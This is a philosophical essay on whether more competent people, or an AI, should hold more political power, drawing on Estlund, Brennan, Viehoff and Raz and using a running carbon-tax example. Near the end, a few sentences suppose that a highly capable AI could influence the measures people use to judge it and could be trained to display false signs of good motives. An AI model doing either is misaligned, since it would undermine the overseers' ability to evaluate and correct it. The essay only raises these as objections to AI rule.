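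It is therefore crucial whether elections pass the test, and the evidence of bias is a serious reason to doubt that they do. Williams (2022) argues in *The Problem of Political Credibility* that reasonable citizens should not be confident that democratic decisions reveal what promotes justice and the common good. He would base a state's legitimacy on the more easily observed fact that people settle their disputes by voting and not by violence.

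Estlund can answer that "better than chance" is a low bar. A modest bias would be enough to cancel a modest advantage that graduates have over other voters, but only a very large one would make a whole democracy, with its press, debates and repeated elections, do worse than a coin toss. This makes doubts about democracy harder to sustain than doubts about graduates, but not unreasonable, particularly as Estlund himself says that voters could easily do worse than chance.

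Mulligan sees three possible responses. We could conclude that no government is legitimate, abandon the requirement, or demand more of an objection before calling it reasonable. He prefers the last, and would require at least some evidence for the objection. This seems right, but it constrains both sides. A democrat could no longer dismiss every epistocracy by supposing that it has some hidden flaw. And an epistocrat who opposed equal votes would need evidence that democracies do badly overall, not just that voters have some biases.

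### Does the requirement pass its own test?

Many thoughtful people don't accept this requirement. If they are reasonable, the requirement isn't acceptable to every reasonable view, so by its own standard nobody may use it to justify political power. Bajaj (2017), in *Self-defeat and the foundations of public reason*, attributes versions of this objection to philosophers including Steven Wall, Raz and Enoch.

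Estlund accepts that the requirement applies to itself. He sees nothing wrong with that in principle, since a rule that all rules must be posted in public also applies to itself, and posting it satisfies it. However, the requirement can pass its own test only if all qualified people agree about who is qualified. Redheads could not be the people whose acceptance matters, for example, because many redheads would find that absurd. But the members of a closed sect, such as the Branch Davidians in Estlund's example, might all agree that only they count. The sect's version would then pass its own test as well as his does, so passing can't show which version is correct.

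Estlund therefore claims that his version of the requirement is true as well as acceptable to everyone it counts as qualified. To ensure that it is acceptable to them, he adds the condition that anyone who rejects it is not qualified.

This makes the theory consistent, but it means that Wall's objections would not count. He may be as decent and well informed as anyone else, but he disagrees with Estlund about a difficult point in philosophy. Estlund says that "qualified" is a technical term, so we should not expect it to cover everyone we would ordinarily call reasonable. But the requirement was attractive because it seemed to offer a justification to people who conscientiously disagree, and it is less attractive if it excludes some of them by definition.

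Bajaj would not exclude people who give plausible weight to freedom, equality and fairness. He argues instead that theorists have misunderstood the role of the requirement, which he says is not part of the basis of the laws that satisfy it. When a government defends a speed limit by pointing to deaths on the road, for example, the requirement is a test of that argument and not one of its premises, so perhaps the requirement itself needn't be acceptable to everyone. Wall thinks the test can't be cleanly separated from the argument, since a full justification of a law includes an account of what makes the justification good enough. Bajaj is more convincing about ordinary laws, because a driver can accept the case for a speed limit without having any view about public justification. However, neither solution gives us a reason to believe the requirement, and Estlund's only argument for it is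 still his short one from toleration.

### An AI that ranks no citizen above another

These objections don't defeat a more modest requirement, that a state may not coerce people on the basis of a claim that decent, informed people can reject with some evidence on their side. This requirement still rules out government based on Catholic doctrine or on most human claims to superior political wisdom. It doesn't rule out every epistocracy, and democracies have to satisfy it too.

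Suppose someone proposes to let an AI set the carbon tax because it judges such questions better than any of us. The claim that the AI judges best is not by itself an invidious comparison, because Estlund's thesis is about comparisons among citizens, and an AI isn't a citizen. The proposal's supporters place a professor of economics and a teenager who has just left school equally below the AI, so neither can complain that a neighbour was given an extra vote and they weren't.

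But the requirement doesn't apply only to rankings of citizens. Imagine a state that takes its laws directly from scripture, with no priests to interpret it. All its citizens are equal before the text. An atheist can still object, because the state is coercing him on the basis of a claim about scripture that he reasonably rejects. An AI's reliability is also a claim that people might dispute. If it sets the carbon tax, its supporters have to defend the value judgments behind the figure as well as the forecasts. They also have to defend an additional relation of rule, as Mill did. Under majority rule nobody is formally and permanently subject to a machine, while under this proposal everybody is. (Whether people who are equally subject to an AI remain one another's equals is a separate matter.)

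Rankings of citizens can also return if the evidence that the AI is reliable depends on some citizens' judgment. Suppose most people can't test the AI themselves and rely on a panel of scientists to certify it. A citizen who doubts the AI can then ask why the panel's judgment should outweigh his own, and the answer will be that its members are better judges than he is. The same problem arises if the company that trained the AI decided which answers to moral questions were correct. A long public record of forecasts that anyone could check would avoid the problem for factual claims. It is much less clear what a similar record for moral judgments would look like.

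If no reasonable person could any longer deny the AI's superiority, Estlund's concession to Caplan about economists would apply to it. Estlund chooses the most reliable procedure among those that are generally acceptable, and he gives fairness no independent weight that could favour voting. The puzzle about the deck of cards wouldn't help the case for parliament either. The owner of a steelworks could think a tax of $140 absurd and still have a duty to pay it, just as an outvoted citizen can have a duty to obey a law he thinks is wrong.

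Lippert-Rasmussen has an argument that would apply even then. Who makes a decision can affect what it can achieve, since people may resist experts' orders or put less effort into carrying out decisions they had no part in. Suppose firms would pay a $70 tax passed by parliament but evade a $90 tax imposed by an AI. Parliament's tax would cut emissions more, even though the $90 tax would be the better policy if firms paid it. An AI that foresaw this could impose a $70 tax itself, but firms might evade that too.

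## What is the best case for giving more power to the more competent?

An epistocrat who argues that the wise are entitled to rule has to answer Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?" The American philosopher Jason Brennan would rather ask voters that question. As Brennan (2011) points out in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, each citizen in an electorate of a million holds a millionth of the power to choose who makes everyone's laws. Even that tiny share is power over other people, and he thinks giving it to ignorant, irrational or bigoted citizens requires justification.

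### Bad juries and bad electorates

Brennan asks us to imagine three juries. The first convicts the defendant without paying attention to the trial. The second follows some of the evidence but decides by wishful thinking and bizarre conspiracy theories. The third convicts a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) adds a jury that can't understand the case and a jury that takes bribes, as Kogelmann (2022) explains in *Finding the Epistocrats*. In Brennan's view, none of these defendants has a duty to accept the verdict, and it would be wrong for the state to enforce it.

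He derives what he calls the competence principle from such cases. According to this principle, it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, because of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way. The last clause means that a body's good record does not excuse a single decision made badly. If a panel of jurors decides fifty cases carefully and sleeps through the next one, the defendant in that case can reply that the other trials have nothing to do with him.

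The principle doesn't require correct decisions. The jury that ignored the trial violated it even if the man they convicted happened to be guilty. Brennan compares the jury to a doctor who chooses a treatment for bronchitis by asking a witchdoctor to read the letters in alphabet soup. Even if the letters happen to spell the right drug, the doctor has wronged the patient by taking such a risk. This gives Brennan's view an advantage over the view that being right confers authority, because we can tell that a jury ignored the trial without knowing the right verdict.

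Brennan then applies the principle to governments, which also force momentous decisions on people who can't walk away. Few readers will object when he says that police officers, judges and central bankers must be competent. But voters choose the politicians who appoint many of these people, and voters can fail in the same ways as jurors. A majority might pick a president at random, or because of crank economics, or because the other candidate is black. It would impose that ruler on people who voted carefully, and on children and resident foreigners, who couldn't vote.

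The competence principle counts against an incompetent electorate, but it doesn't obviously count against a competent electorate with some incompetent members. If uninformed people vote at random, their votes roughly cancel out and the informed minority settles the result, an effect known as the miracle of aggregation. Brennan replies that most democratic theorists now think the models behind this don't fit real elections. He adds that a verdict against a black defendant would lose its authority if some jurors turned out to be rabid racists. But a criminal verdict usually has to be unanimous or nearly so, so a few racist jurors can decide it, whereas a few incompetent voters in a large electorate may not affect the result. His argument therefore depends on whether voters' mistakes are random or lean the same way.

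### What voters don't know

Brennan wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2016) that political scientists had studied voters' knowledge for 60 years, with depressing results. According to surveys such as the American National Election Studies, the median voter doesn't know what the unemployment rate is or whether it is rising. Brennan attributes this to incentives rather than stupidity. If a philanthropist offered you $10 million to pass an introductory economics exam, you would probably study for it. If passing gave you only a 1 in 100 million chance of winning the money, you wouldn't bother, because that chance would be worth ten cents. He thinks a single vote gives people about as little reason to study.

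Brennan's evidence that voters err in the same direction matters more than his evidence that they are ignorant, because random errors might cancel out. He cites Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) and Scott Althaus's *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Althaus estimated what Americans would want if they all had full political knowledge but their demographics stayed the same, and found that it differed systematically from what they actually want. Brennan also cites papers by Andrew Healy, who found that voters punish incumbents for bad weather. All of this evidence is at least ten years old, and most of it is American.

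Brennan infers that if Caplan and Althaus are right, voters "do worse than random" in choosing leaders and policies. That goes well beyond their findings. Voters can lean away from what they would want if they knew more and still choose better than a lottery would. Brennan himself says the best governments in the world are all democracies with universal adult suffrage, which would be strange if their voters did worse than chance. Perhaps parties, courts and officials correct most of voters' mistakes, but that would make an election much less like a jury's verdict, which can send someone straight to prison.

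The case also needs evidence that informed voters would do better, and some of the evidence suggests otherwise. Drawing on work by Diana Mutz, Brennan calls the most politically active citizens "cartoon ideologues". *Against Epistocracy* notes that political knowledge is linked to dogmatism and that social scientists disagree with one another, and argues that Brennan therefore hasn't shown that experts' errors would be less damaging than voters'. Gibbons (2022) replies that critics have overlooked complications in the psychological data, and that epistocrats might be able to select people who are rational as well as knowledgeable. But *Rational Incompetence of Voters* (2025) argues that asymmetric signals about the options can make even reasonable, informed voters incompetent without anyone misleading them, and that experts can fail for the same reason.

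There is good evidence that many voters know little and that this affects what they want, but much weaker evidence that most electorates resemble the sleeping jury.

### Who should not be boss

Brennan accepts that expertise doesn't make anyone a boss. He says his argument needs only an "anti-authority tenet", which holds that when citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, this justifies not giving them political authority over others. Unlike Estlund's authority tenet, it only disqualifies people and leaves open whether anyone should rule at all.

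This is a good reply, and it avoids the expert/boss fallacy. But an incompetent surgeon who is dismissed doesn't become anyone's patient, whereas an incompetent citizen who loses the vote must still obey laws that other people make, and now has no say in them. The remaining voters' power over that citizen needs a justification, and the anti-authority tenet doesn't provide one.

Brennan answers that universal suffrage needs a justification too, and that he is choosing between two imperfect systems. For the sake of argument, he grants Estlund that any voting exam would violate the acceptability requirement, because reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. In one of his examples, a woman knows nothing about the candidates except that her clever, reasonable sister supports one of them, so she might vote well and still fail the exam.

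But reasonable people also disagree about the voting age. Some 17-year-olds would vote more wisely than David Duke, a former leader of the Ku Klux Klan, yet only Duke is allowed to vote. Brennan considers this a real injustice but not a terrible one, and thinks a well-run exam would be about as bad. He thinks universal suffrage is worse, about as bad as enforcing every jury's verdict even when the jurors admit they weren't listening.

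The comparison with voting ages helps Brennan less than he suggests. Everyone who lives long enough reaches 18, so an age limit treats citizens alike over their lives. Brennan says that nearly anyone could pass an exam with enough effort, and he would let a three-year-old prodigy vote. But a 50-year-old who has failed the exam six times is ruled by his neighbours in a way that a teenager waiting for a birthday is not. The comparison with juries assumes that actual electorates are about as bad as the imaginary ones, and that assumption is the part of his case with the weakest evidence.

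### From exams to simulated voters

Brennan would keep constitutional rights, judicial review and widespread political power rather than install philosopher-kings, partly because concentrated power invites abuse. Within those limits, he and other epistocrats have proposed several ways to give competence more influence.

The simplest form of epistocracy is restricted suffrage. Citizens could qualify to vote by answering questions from the American National Election Studies, passing the citizenship exam, or scoring three or higher on the Advanced Placement exams in economics and political science, which American students take at school. In another version, the state draws 10,000 citizens by lot just before an election, and only they may vote, after completing an exercise to build their competence. Epistocrats could also revive Mill's plural voting, giving extra votes to people who pass a test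 of basic political knowledge.

The epistocratic veto keeps universal suffrage but adds a council that can strike down laws. Any citizen who passes a demanding test can join it. The council can't make laws, appoint officials or issue regulations.

Brennan's most original proposal is government by "simulated oracle". Every citizen states which policies they support, takes a short test of political knowledge and reports details such as age, income and race. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would support if everyone were well informed, and the government enacts that. Suppose 1,000 people vote on a carbon tax of $90:

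| | Voters | Passed the test | Passed and support the tax | Failed and support the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 600 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| Countryside | 400 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

In an ordinary referendum, 350 people support the tax and it loses. If only those who passed the test may vote, it wins with 190 of 350 votes, largely because six in seven of these voters live in the city. The simulated oracle applies the 60% support among informed city voters to all 600 people in the city, and the 20% support among informed rural voters to everyone in the countryside. This in effect gives each informed rural voter eight votes, and the tax loses again, with 440 supporters out of 1,000.

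This stops the city from gaining power just because more of its residents passed. But it assumes that 350 uninformed rural voters would agree with the 50 informed ones if they learned more, and those 50 may have studied politics because they were already unusual.

Brennan's argument about juries fits restricted suffrage best, because its anti-authority tenet supports a minimum standard for voters. The tenet doesn't justify giving a competent professor two votes and a competent plumber one, or letting a council overrule competent voters. An epistocrat who wants those schemes has to argue that they produce better results.

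Brennan admits that epistocracy might not produce better results. Parties might rig the exam, and he would trust Denmark more than Italy to run one, though he thinks Italy needs it more. He suggests letting voters choose the exam, since it may be easier to say what a good voter should know than to know it. He also suggests trying the system first in one American state, such as New Hampshire. *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* (2025) argues that critics have exaggerated the danger of rigging, and that if it is serious enough to rule out epistocracy, it also counts against many other institutions. Somin (2019), in *The Promise and Peril of Epistocracy*, largely accepts Brennan's criticism of democracy but suspects that we lack the knowledge to make epistocracy work well.

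Goldstein, in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, objects specifically to the veto. He relies on a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites gave poor people the vote. When elites feared revolution, their promises to share wealth weren't credible, because they could break them once the danger had passed. Universal suffrage made the promises credible because it gave the majority control over redistribution and was hard to reverse. A veto council would return some of that control to people whose preferences differ systematically from the median voter's. Goldstein leaves open how large this problem would be and whether it would be worse than democracies' own failures to keep promises.

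An exam also can't test whether people will use their knowledge well. In *Against Epistocracy*, Moraro (2018) complains that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. Kogelmann similarly argues that nobody can stop a racist from writing on an exam paper that he always tries to act justly. If the state instead looked for an outward sign of good motives, such as volunteering, people who wanted power would start to volunteer, and the sign would become less reliable. Brennan says that voters already tend to vote for the national interest, but Kogelmann finds that much of the research Brennan cites shows only that they don't vote for their own material interests. In some of those studies, party loyalty or racial prejudice drove voters' views.

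### When knowing better might be enough

Estlund (2019) also tries to make the epistocrat's case as strong as possible. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, he asks whether democracy could still be required if another system would perform far better. He supposes that the other system gives some people more voting power because they are better able to make good political decisions, and he does not personally doubt that such people exist.

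He first rejects the idea that people in a democracy rule themselves, since a driver who voted against a speed limit is under the power of the people who voted for it. Symmetrical subjection distinguishes democracy, meaning that no one has legal power over another that the other lacks over them. The driver has the same power over her neighbours as they have over her. This differs from having an equal say. Citizens could have equal votes on a street's name without having power over one another, because a street name doesn't force anyone to do anything. A speed limit does, so if some drivers had two votes each on it, the others would be asymmetrically subject to those drivers.

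Estlund explores the hypothesis that everyone has a right against asymmetrical subjection, and compares it to the right against paternalism. He uses "paternalism" broadly, to mean interfering with someone's choices to prevent imprudence or wrongdoing. Knowing better is often not enough to justify such interference. For example, a friend who is better with money is not entitled to take over your bank account just because you would end up richer.

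But the right has limits, since parents may stop a four-year-old from drinking bleach. Estlund thinks two conditions explain such cases: the person's competence falls below some threshold, and the interference prevents serious enough mistakes. He calls this the "competence gap proviso", but stresses that a gap in competence is probably not sufficient. If you manage your money competently, a financial genius has no more right to take over than an ordinary friend, however much better the genius would do.

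The right against asymmetrical subjection might have a similar limit. Better decisions wouldn't normally justify giving some adults more power than others, but they might if the electorate were incompetent enough and the alternative sufficiently better. Giving some adults more power would count as interference even in a country that had never been a democracy, because Estlund measures interference against the symmetry people have a right to, not against their previous system.

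Democracies already deny children the vote, apparently because they lack competence, so it is hard to reject outright the idea of giving more power to the more competent. Estlund therefore defines epistocracy here as a system with an "unconventionally high competence threshold" for voting. A democrat then has to explain why the usual threshold is justified and a much higher one isn't.

Estlund thinks the analogy with paternalism, which suggests that epistocrats treat citizens like children, gives democrats only a weak argument. The right against paternalism comes from a strong claim to run one's own life, but voters help to run other people's lives, and their claim to do that without interference is much weaker. For example, a man's right to ruin his own lungs doesn't imply a right to vote for policies that ruin everyone's air.

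Paternalism also differs from epistocracy in a way that might help democrats. When a democracy makes its citizens wear seat belts for their own good, everybody is subject to the law and has the same power over it. So even if the state may sometimes interfere for people's own good, it doesn't follow that some citizens may have more power than others, and the right against such unequal power may be harder to override. Supporters of sugar taxes could use this point against Brennan and Freiman, who argue in *Why Paternalists Must Endorse Epistocracy* that the usual case for restricting what people buy also supports restricting how they vote.

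Estlund doesn't say how low competence has to fall, how great the improvement must be, or whether any actual electorate is bad enough. But he thinks every equality-based defence of democracy faces the same challenge. For example, if democracy matters because it prevents social hierarchy, one can ask whether preventing that hierarchy is worth many unjust laws. He also asks of his own acceptability requirement why it is so important to satisfy reasonable people who are mistaken, if this means giving up decisions that are much more just.

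He thinks democrats can answer in two compatible ways. They can argue that equality outweighs the better decisions epistocracy would produce, or that democracy decides well enough to make epistocracy's advantage small. He has long doubted that the argument from equality is enough without the one about quality. He says democrats owe the challenge an answer, but he doesn't claim that none exists. The abstract of the published *Epistocratic Paternalism* is firmer about the general principle, calling the prohibition on taking charge because one knows better "unlikely to be absolute".

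### If the most competent candidate is an AI

Rost writes that a superintelligent agent would represent the epistocratic argument "carried to its logical extreme". That fits Plato and perhaps Mill, but not Brennan's argument about juries, which sets a minimum standard and does not rank the people who meet it. An AI might get every question right on the voting exam. A Norwegian economist might do the same on the American exam, but nobody would think this gave her a vote in American elections, let alone power over Americans. Passing would remove one objection to her having power, but she would still need a positive claim to it.

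Standards of competence rise as better methods appear. A doctor who diagnosed fractures without X-rays would be negligent today, but X-rays haven't disqualified doctors. Similarly, if AI systems came to judge policy far better than people do, the competence principle might require a parliament to consult the AI before setting the carbon tax, and to have a reason for departing from its advice. This is a considerable demand, but a parliament could satisfy it and still decide for itself. An epistocrat who argued that no parliament relying on human judgment would then be competent, and that only the AI would be left, would overlook this possibility.

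Brennan's principle would also constrain an AI that held office. A good record doesn't excuse a bad decision, so a steelworks could reject a tax that the AI had set because of a malfunction, even if its other 99 decisions were sound. But the steelworks would need to discover the malfunction. Jurors can admit that they weren't listening, but Rost argues that people may be unable to evaluate a far more capable system independently, and that it might influence the measures they use to judge it.

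Good motives would be hard to verify too. Kogelmann's objection about exams seems to apply to rule by AI, although *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't. A developer who knew which signs of good motives a government was looking for could train a system to display them, just as ambitious citizens would start to volunteer in order to seem well motivated.

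The simulated oracle would estimate which tax citizens would want if they were informed, which might seem a more modest job for an AI than judging which tax is best. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) defends using AI models of collective judgment to help a public understand itself, but argues that making their results binding would be "profoundly disempowering". If an AI reports that 44% of an informed public would support the carbon tax, people who doubt the figure can argue about it before they vote, but if the report is binding, they have to obey it without any vote being held.

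Estlund's argument threatens democracy more when the proposed ruler is an AI, because the competence gap could be enormous. Rule by an AI that citizens couldn't overrule would also be a clear case of asymmetrical subjection, like rule by a monarch who is above the law. But on his account of paternalism, a large gap isn't enough to justify paternalism. Building a much more capable machine doesn't make any adult less competent, just as someone who manages her own money well is still competent to do so after a genius moves in next door. If the right to democracy also depends on meeting a threshold of competence, a competent electorate keeps that right however good the AI becomes.

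The threshold may not apply to electorates. In private life it protects people who mostly risk harming themselves, but a competent electorate can do terrible harm to others. Suppose it votes for a war that the AI correctly predicts will kill two million people abroad. The voters' competence is a poor reason to let those people die, and anyone who thinks democracy must prevail even then holds the absolute view that Estlund finds implausible. The difference between a carbon tax of $70 and one of $90 is a much weaker reason to override anyone's rights.

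Even in the case of the war, an epistocrat would have to compare the AI's rule with what voters would do after hearing its advice, not with what they would do without it. The better the AI is at explaining its predictions, the more of its advantage a democracy can gain by taking its advice. An AI government would then decide better only where voters or their representatives heard good advice and rejected it. If they did so rarely, or only over small matters, the gap would be too small to justify taking away their power. But if they kept doing so when millions of lives were at stake, it would be much harder to say that they were above the threshold.

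## Can a whole public identify the same expert and follow it?

Even if an electorate had ignored good advice so often, and caused so many deaths by doing so, that it lost its claim to decide, its members would still have to work out whom to obey. Viehoff bases a separate case against epistocracy on this difficulty in *Authority and Expertise* (2016). He starts from Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which is about as favourable to experts as any, and grants that some people know better than others what a country ought to do. He doesn't use the acceptability requirement, so he doesn't have to say whose views count as reasonable. He argues that citizens often can't identify an expert reliably enough to benefit from obeying one, and that those who can will identify different experts.

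### Authority as a service

Raz's service conception, set out in *The Problem of Authority*, holds that an authority is justified when obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. For example, the owner of a steelworks ought to bear a fair share of the cost of climate change whatever the law says. But she doesn't know what a fair share is, and if she works it out herself she will probably go easy on her own firm. If a government can calculate the figure better than she can, she will come closer to paying her fair share by paying what the government demands. This answers Estlund's "what makes you boss?" by pointing to a benefit for the person who obeys, so the expert doesn't have to deserve anything.

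Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that Raz clearly imposes on legitimate authority. First, people must do better at acting on their reasons by following the authority than by using their own judgment, which Raz calls the normal justification thesis. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding it for oneself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a team of government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than he would choose himself, but it may still be better for him to choose his own. Third, the authority must base its orders on reasons that apply to its subjects. A tax that a government designs to reward its donors fails this condition.

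On Raz's view, a binding order replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani (2021) imagines a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member may think a slide would be fun, but the board has already weighed the fun against the risks. If she reopens the question whenever she disagrees, she loses the benefit of the board's better judgment. Raz allows exceptions for clear mistakes. If a misprint turned a $90 carbon tax into a $9,000 one, nobody would have to redo the economics to see the mistake.

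Authority therefore varies by person and subject. An engineer who understands furnace emissions better than the ministry does may have no duty to follow its guidance on furnaces, though she should follow its rules on food safety. So Raz doubts that states have all the authority they claim over every person and subject. He thinks much of the authority they do have comes from their ability to get people to act together.

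Critics think that benefiting the subject isn't enough to justify authority. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that it is the wrong kind of reason for authority. In one of his examples, a client would do best by following all her financial adviser's instructions. She may be foolish to ignore them, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she obey. Raz replies that we can have a duty to follow someone's directives without owing that duty to them.

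Thomas Christiano offers a harder case, in which George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would be worse at it than anyone else they could hire. He will slow production most by taking the job and following their orders. Raz's test therefore implies that the Nazis have authority over him, which is very hard to believe.

These objections suggest that Raz's test is too easy to pass, so they don't help the epistocrat. Viehoff points out that if justifications like Raz's fail, the claim that people must obey experts loses its best support. He also argues that political experts would normally fail even Raz's test.

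### Obeying experts and appointing them

Viehoff distinguishes what he calls the expertise-obedience claim, that people must obey someone because she is an expert, from the expertise-office claim, that experts should fill positions whose authority comes from somewhere else.

A port may need a harbour master because its ships will collide if their captains follow different people. This need for coordination gives the post its authority. The port would do well to appoint the best navigator, but if it mistakenly appoints a worse one, captains must still obey the person in the post. The obedience claim, applied to ports, would require captains to obey the better navigator instead.

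Viehoff mainly argues against the obedience claim. He finds little merit in the idea that experts are simply entitled to obedience, since we could respect them just as well by listening carefully or giving them trophies. The remaining possibility is that obeying an expert compensates for our own poor judgment, much as Raz describes.

To rule a whole country well, an expert would need moral expertise as well as technical skill. If a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, a doctor who can't reach him may have authority to tell another passenger what to do. The doctor doesn't need special insight into ethics, because the other passenger already has a duty to help the patient. But governments usually give orders that don't depend on such a goal, such as telling parents to send their children to school. To judge these matters well, a ruler has to weigh every competing consideration.

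### How well must a citizen choose?

An expert's better judgment benefits citizens only if they can tell whom to obey, which Viehoff calls the identifiability condition. The condition applies because obeying an expert is supposed to remedy unreliable judgment, and it can't do that if finding the expert takes the same unreliable judgment. Reasons in general don't have to meet this condition. A person can have a reason to avoid a poisoned well without being able to know that it is poisoned.

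Some simple arithmetic makes the condition more precise. Suppose a citizen has to decide which of two carbon taxes is better. Alone, she is right with probability *s*. The true expert is right with probability *e*, and whoever she would follow by mistake is right with probability *r*. She picks the true expert with probability *q*. If she follows whomever she picks, her chance of being right is

*q* × *e* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

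As long as the expert is better than she is and the wrong guide is worse, this is an improvement only if

*q* > (*s* − *r*) / (*e* − *r*)

If she is right 60% of the time, the expert 90% and the wrong guide 40%, she gains by deferring as long as she finds the expert more than 40% of the time. If the wrong guide is always wrong, perhaps because a lobby pays him to mislead people, that threshold rises to about 67%. With ten equally plausible candidates, she would find the expert only 10% of the time and would do better to trust herself.

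Replacing the human expert with an AI that is right 99% of the time lowers the threshold only a little, from 0.4 to 0.34 if the wrong guide is mediocre and from 0.67 to 0.61 if that guide is always wrong. The extra accuracy benefits people who find the AI, but doesn't by itself make it easier to identify.

Viehoff also overstates his condition. He says that citizens must be more reliable at identifying the authority than at judging the matter itself, usually by quite a bit. That holds if the wrong guide is always wrong, because a citizen whose own judgment is right 60% of the time must then pick the expert more than about 67% of the time to gain by deferring. But if the wrong guide is right 40% of the time, she can gain even if she picks the expert only half the time. With these figures, his claim is true only if the wrong guide is right less than 15% of the time. The danger of deferring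 therefore depends heavily on how unreliable the wrong guides are, and some in politics are very unreliable.

The condition concerns what citizens are able to find out. Viehoff thinks someone who could identify the expert but doesn't bother is still under the expert's authority. Raz is less clear. He writes, in a passage Kirby quotes, that "to exist authorities must be knowable", and he seems to require subjects to have a reliable belief in the authority's legitimacy, though elsewhere he seems not to. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose. If subjects must hold this belief, they still rely on their own judgment when they obey, as Raz wants. But then it is hard to see how a government could have authority over people with false beliefs about what is good for them, which Raz also wants.

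Placani doubts that subjects can know what Raz requires them to know. They would have to judge whether better decisions are worth more than deciding for themselves, and there may be no common scale for the two. She also argues that passing Raz's test gives people a reason to treat an authority *as if* it were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. A defender of Raz can answer that, on his view, a duty to obey just is a reason of the right kind to follow the order, so there is no further fact to believe in. Her point about comparing values is more troublesome. A citizen might know that an AI sets better taxes than parliament without knowing how much better those taxes must be to justify giving up her say.

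### When two groups find different experts

A political authority has to bind most of a country's people. If citizens had duties to obey a thousand different experts, nobody could set a tax. Viehoff therefore adds a convergence condition, which requires the same expert to have authority over most members of the political community.

In many fields, people with different opinions can still agree on who the experts are. Someone who can't make shoes can tell whether a pair fits, and two people who disagree about medicine can both see that one doctor's patients recover more often. Moral judgment is different because we assess other people's moral verdicts with the same ability that we use to reach our own. When a citizen judges an adviser's record on abortion or war, her only standard is her own considered view. She can still learn that someone else is more reliable, if she often disagrees with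 that person at first but agrees after more thought. But two citizens who still disagree after thinking hard will tend to judge the same record differently.

Suppose a country has faced 100 yes-or-no decisions about climate policy, and two advisers, Ada and Ben, gave a verdict on each. Both were right 90 times, but they made their mistakes in different cases. Ada's ten mistakes all placed too much of the burden on poor households today, and Ben's ten all placed too much on future generations. Citizens get 60 right when they have to decide quickly and 90 when they have months to think. But even then, half of them share Ada's bias and half share Ben's.

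When the first half review the record, they think Ada was right in the ten cases she got wrong, and they mark Ben wrong in those cases as well as in the ten he did get wrong. They score Ada at 100 and Ben at 80. The other half give Ben 100 and Ada 80. Each half has correctly identified someone who judges better than its members do in a hurry. But if Ada recommends a carbon tax of $140 and Ben recommends $70, neither can claim that most of the country has more reason to obey them than to obey the other.

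This example also shows a possible way round Viehoff's argument. Ben's admirers give Ada 80, while their own hurried decisions might earn only 60 by the same standard. If having one tax rate matters enough, they have a reason to accept her as second best. They would not have that reason if the disagreement were deep enough. If Ada and Ben had each made 25 such mistakes, both would still be right 75 times in 100, but each half would give the other's favourite only 50, which is worse than 60. Even where a compromise is possible, the country needs some way to choose between Ada and Ben. If it holds a vote, Ada's claim to obedience will depend on winning it as well as on her expertise.

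Viehoff thinks people would face a trade-off if they tried to agree on an expert's methods instead of her verdicts. They could fairly easily see whether someone is impartial and reflective, but many people are, so these traits wouldn't single out one ruler. A fine moral sense might, but citizens would have to use their own moral sense to detect it, and would disagree again.

Because Viehoff's argument is about people as they are, it doesn't need a theory of who is reasonable, and it would apply even in a society that didn't regard its members as equals. But it also implies that people who are bad at recognising experts escape their authority, which seems to reward moral blindness. Viehoff can reply that these people keep all their ordinary duties, such as the duty not to poison a river, and lack only the extra duty to obey. He also sets aside whether expertise could help to justify coercion,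 so an epistocrat could concede that nobody has a duty to obey the wise and still claim that the wise may force people to follow good laws. Estlund's example of the pope counts against that claim, because the pope's pipeline to God doesn't permit him to coerce atheists.

### Following experts without knowing it

Young children benefit from their parents' better judgment without asking who is an expert, because they obey them simply for being their parents. Viehoff calls this policy of obedience opaque, because the person following it doesn't know what justifies it. A policy is transparent if the person does know, as when a patient looks for a doctor from a good medical school because its graduates tend to be good doctors.

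Opaque policies could solve the problem of convergence. Suppose everyone in a town obeys the keeper of the temple out of piety. Nobody disputes who the keeper is, and the keepers give good orders because they happen to spend years studying law and history. Viehoff notes that some people will object to any authority that can't give its subjects the real reason for obeying it, but he relies mainly on a prediction that the arrangement won't last. The keeper enjoys power, respect and gifts, so ambitious people will try to become keeper without studying. Townspeople who don't know that the studying mattered won't notice the change.

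Suppose the keepers are right 90% of the time for 20 years and 40% of the time for the next 40. Over the whole period they are right about 57% of the time, so townspeople who are right 60% of the time would have done better to ignore them from the start. The townspeople would have done better still by obeying for 20 years and then stopping, but they had no way of knowing when to stop.

Parents' authority is safer than rulers' because other adults and the state can step in when parents fail, and because parents can teach their children to stop obeying at a certain age. Rulers have little incentive to tell people to stop obeying, and usually nobody above them can step in. Viehoff considers whether voters could provide this check by removing incompetent politicians. He doubts that this would keep politicians' moral judgment reliable enough, but adds that if it did, the result would be a democratic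 epistocracy that few people would mind.

All this is a conjecture about incentives, and Viehoff presents it as one. Some customs preserve good judgment for a long time without anyone understanding why. But someone who claims authority on the basis of such a custom has to explain why it will stay tied to expertise, which is hard to do without telling people what to look for.

### Can people recognise a reliable AI?

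*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) contrasts a chatbot with a washing machine that uses AI to predict how long a wash will take. The machine's owner can time a few washes and learn how far to trust the prediction. Supporters and opponents of a carbon tax could likewise check an AI's emissions forecasts, or read the results of a forecasting contest. In principle, then, a public could identify the same expert on factual questions.

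A good record still leaves some doubt about any particular answer. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that expertise covers a whole field, while a person's authority on a single question depends on how well founded her belief about it is. An AI might have an excellent record on energy prices and a badly founded view of next year's steel exports. A citizen could catch this by checking the basis of every answer, but she would then be judging the matter at least partly herself rather than simply trusting the AI.

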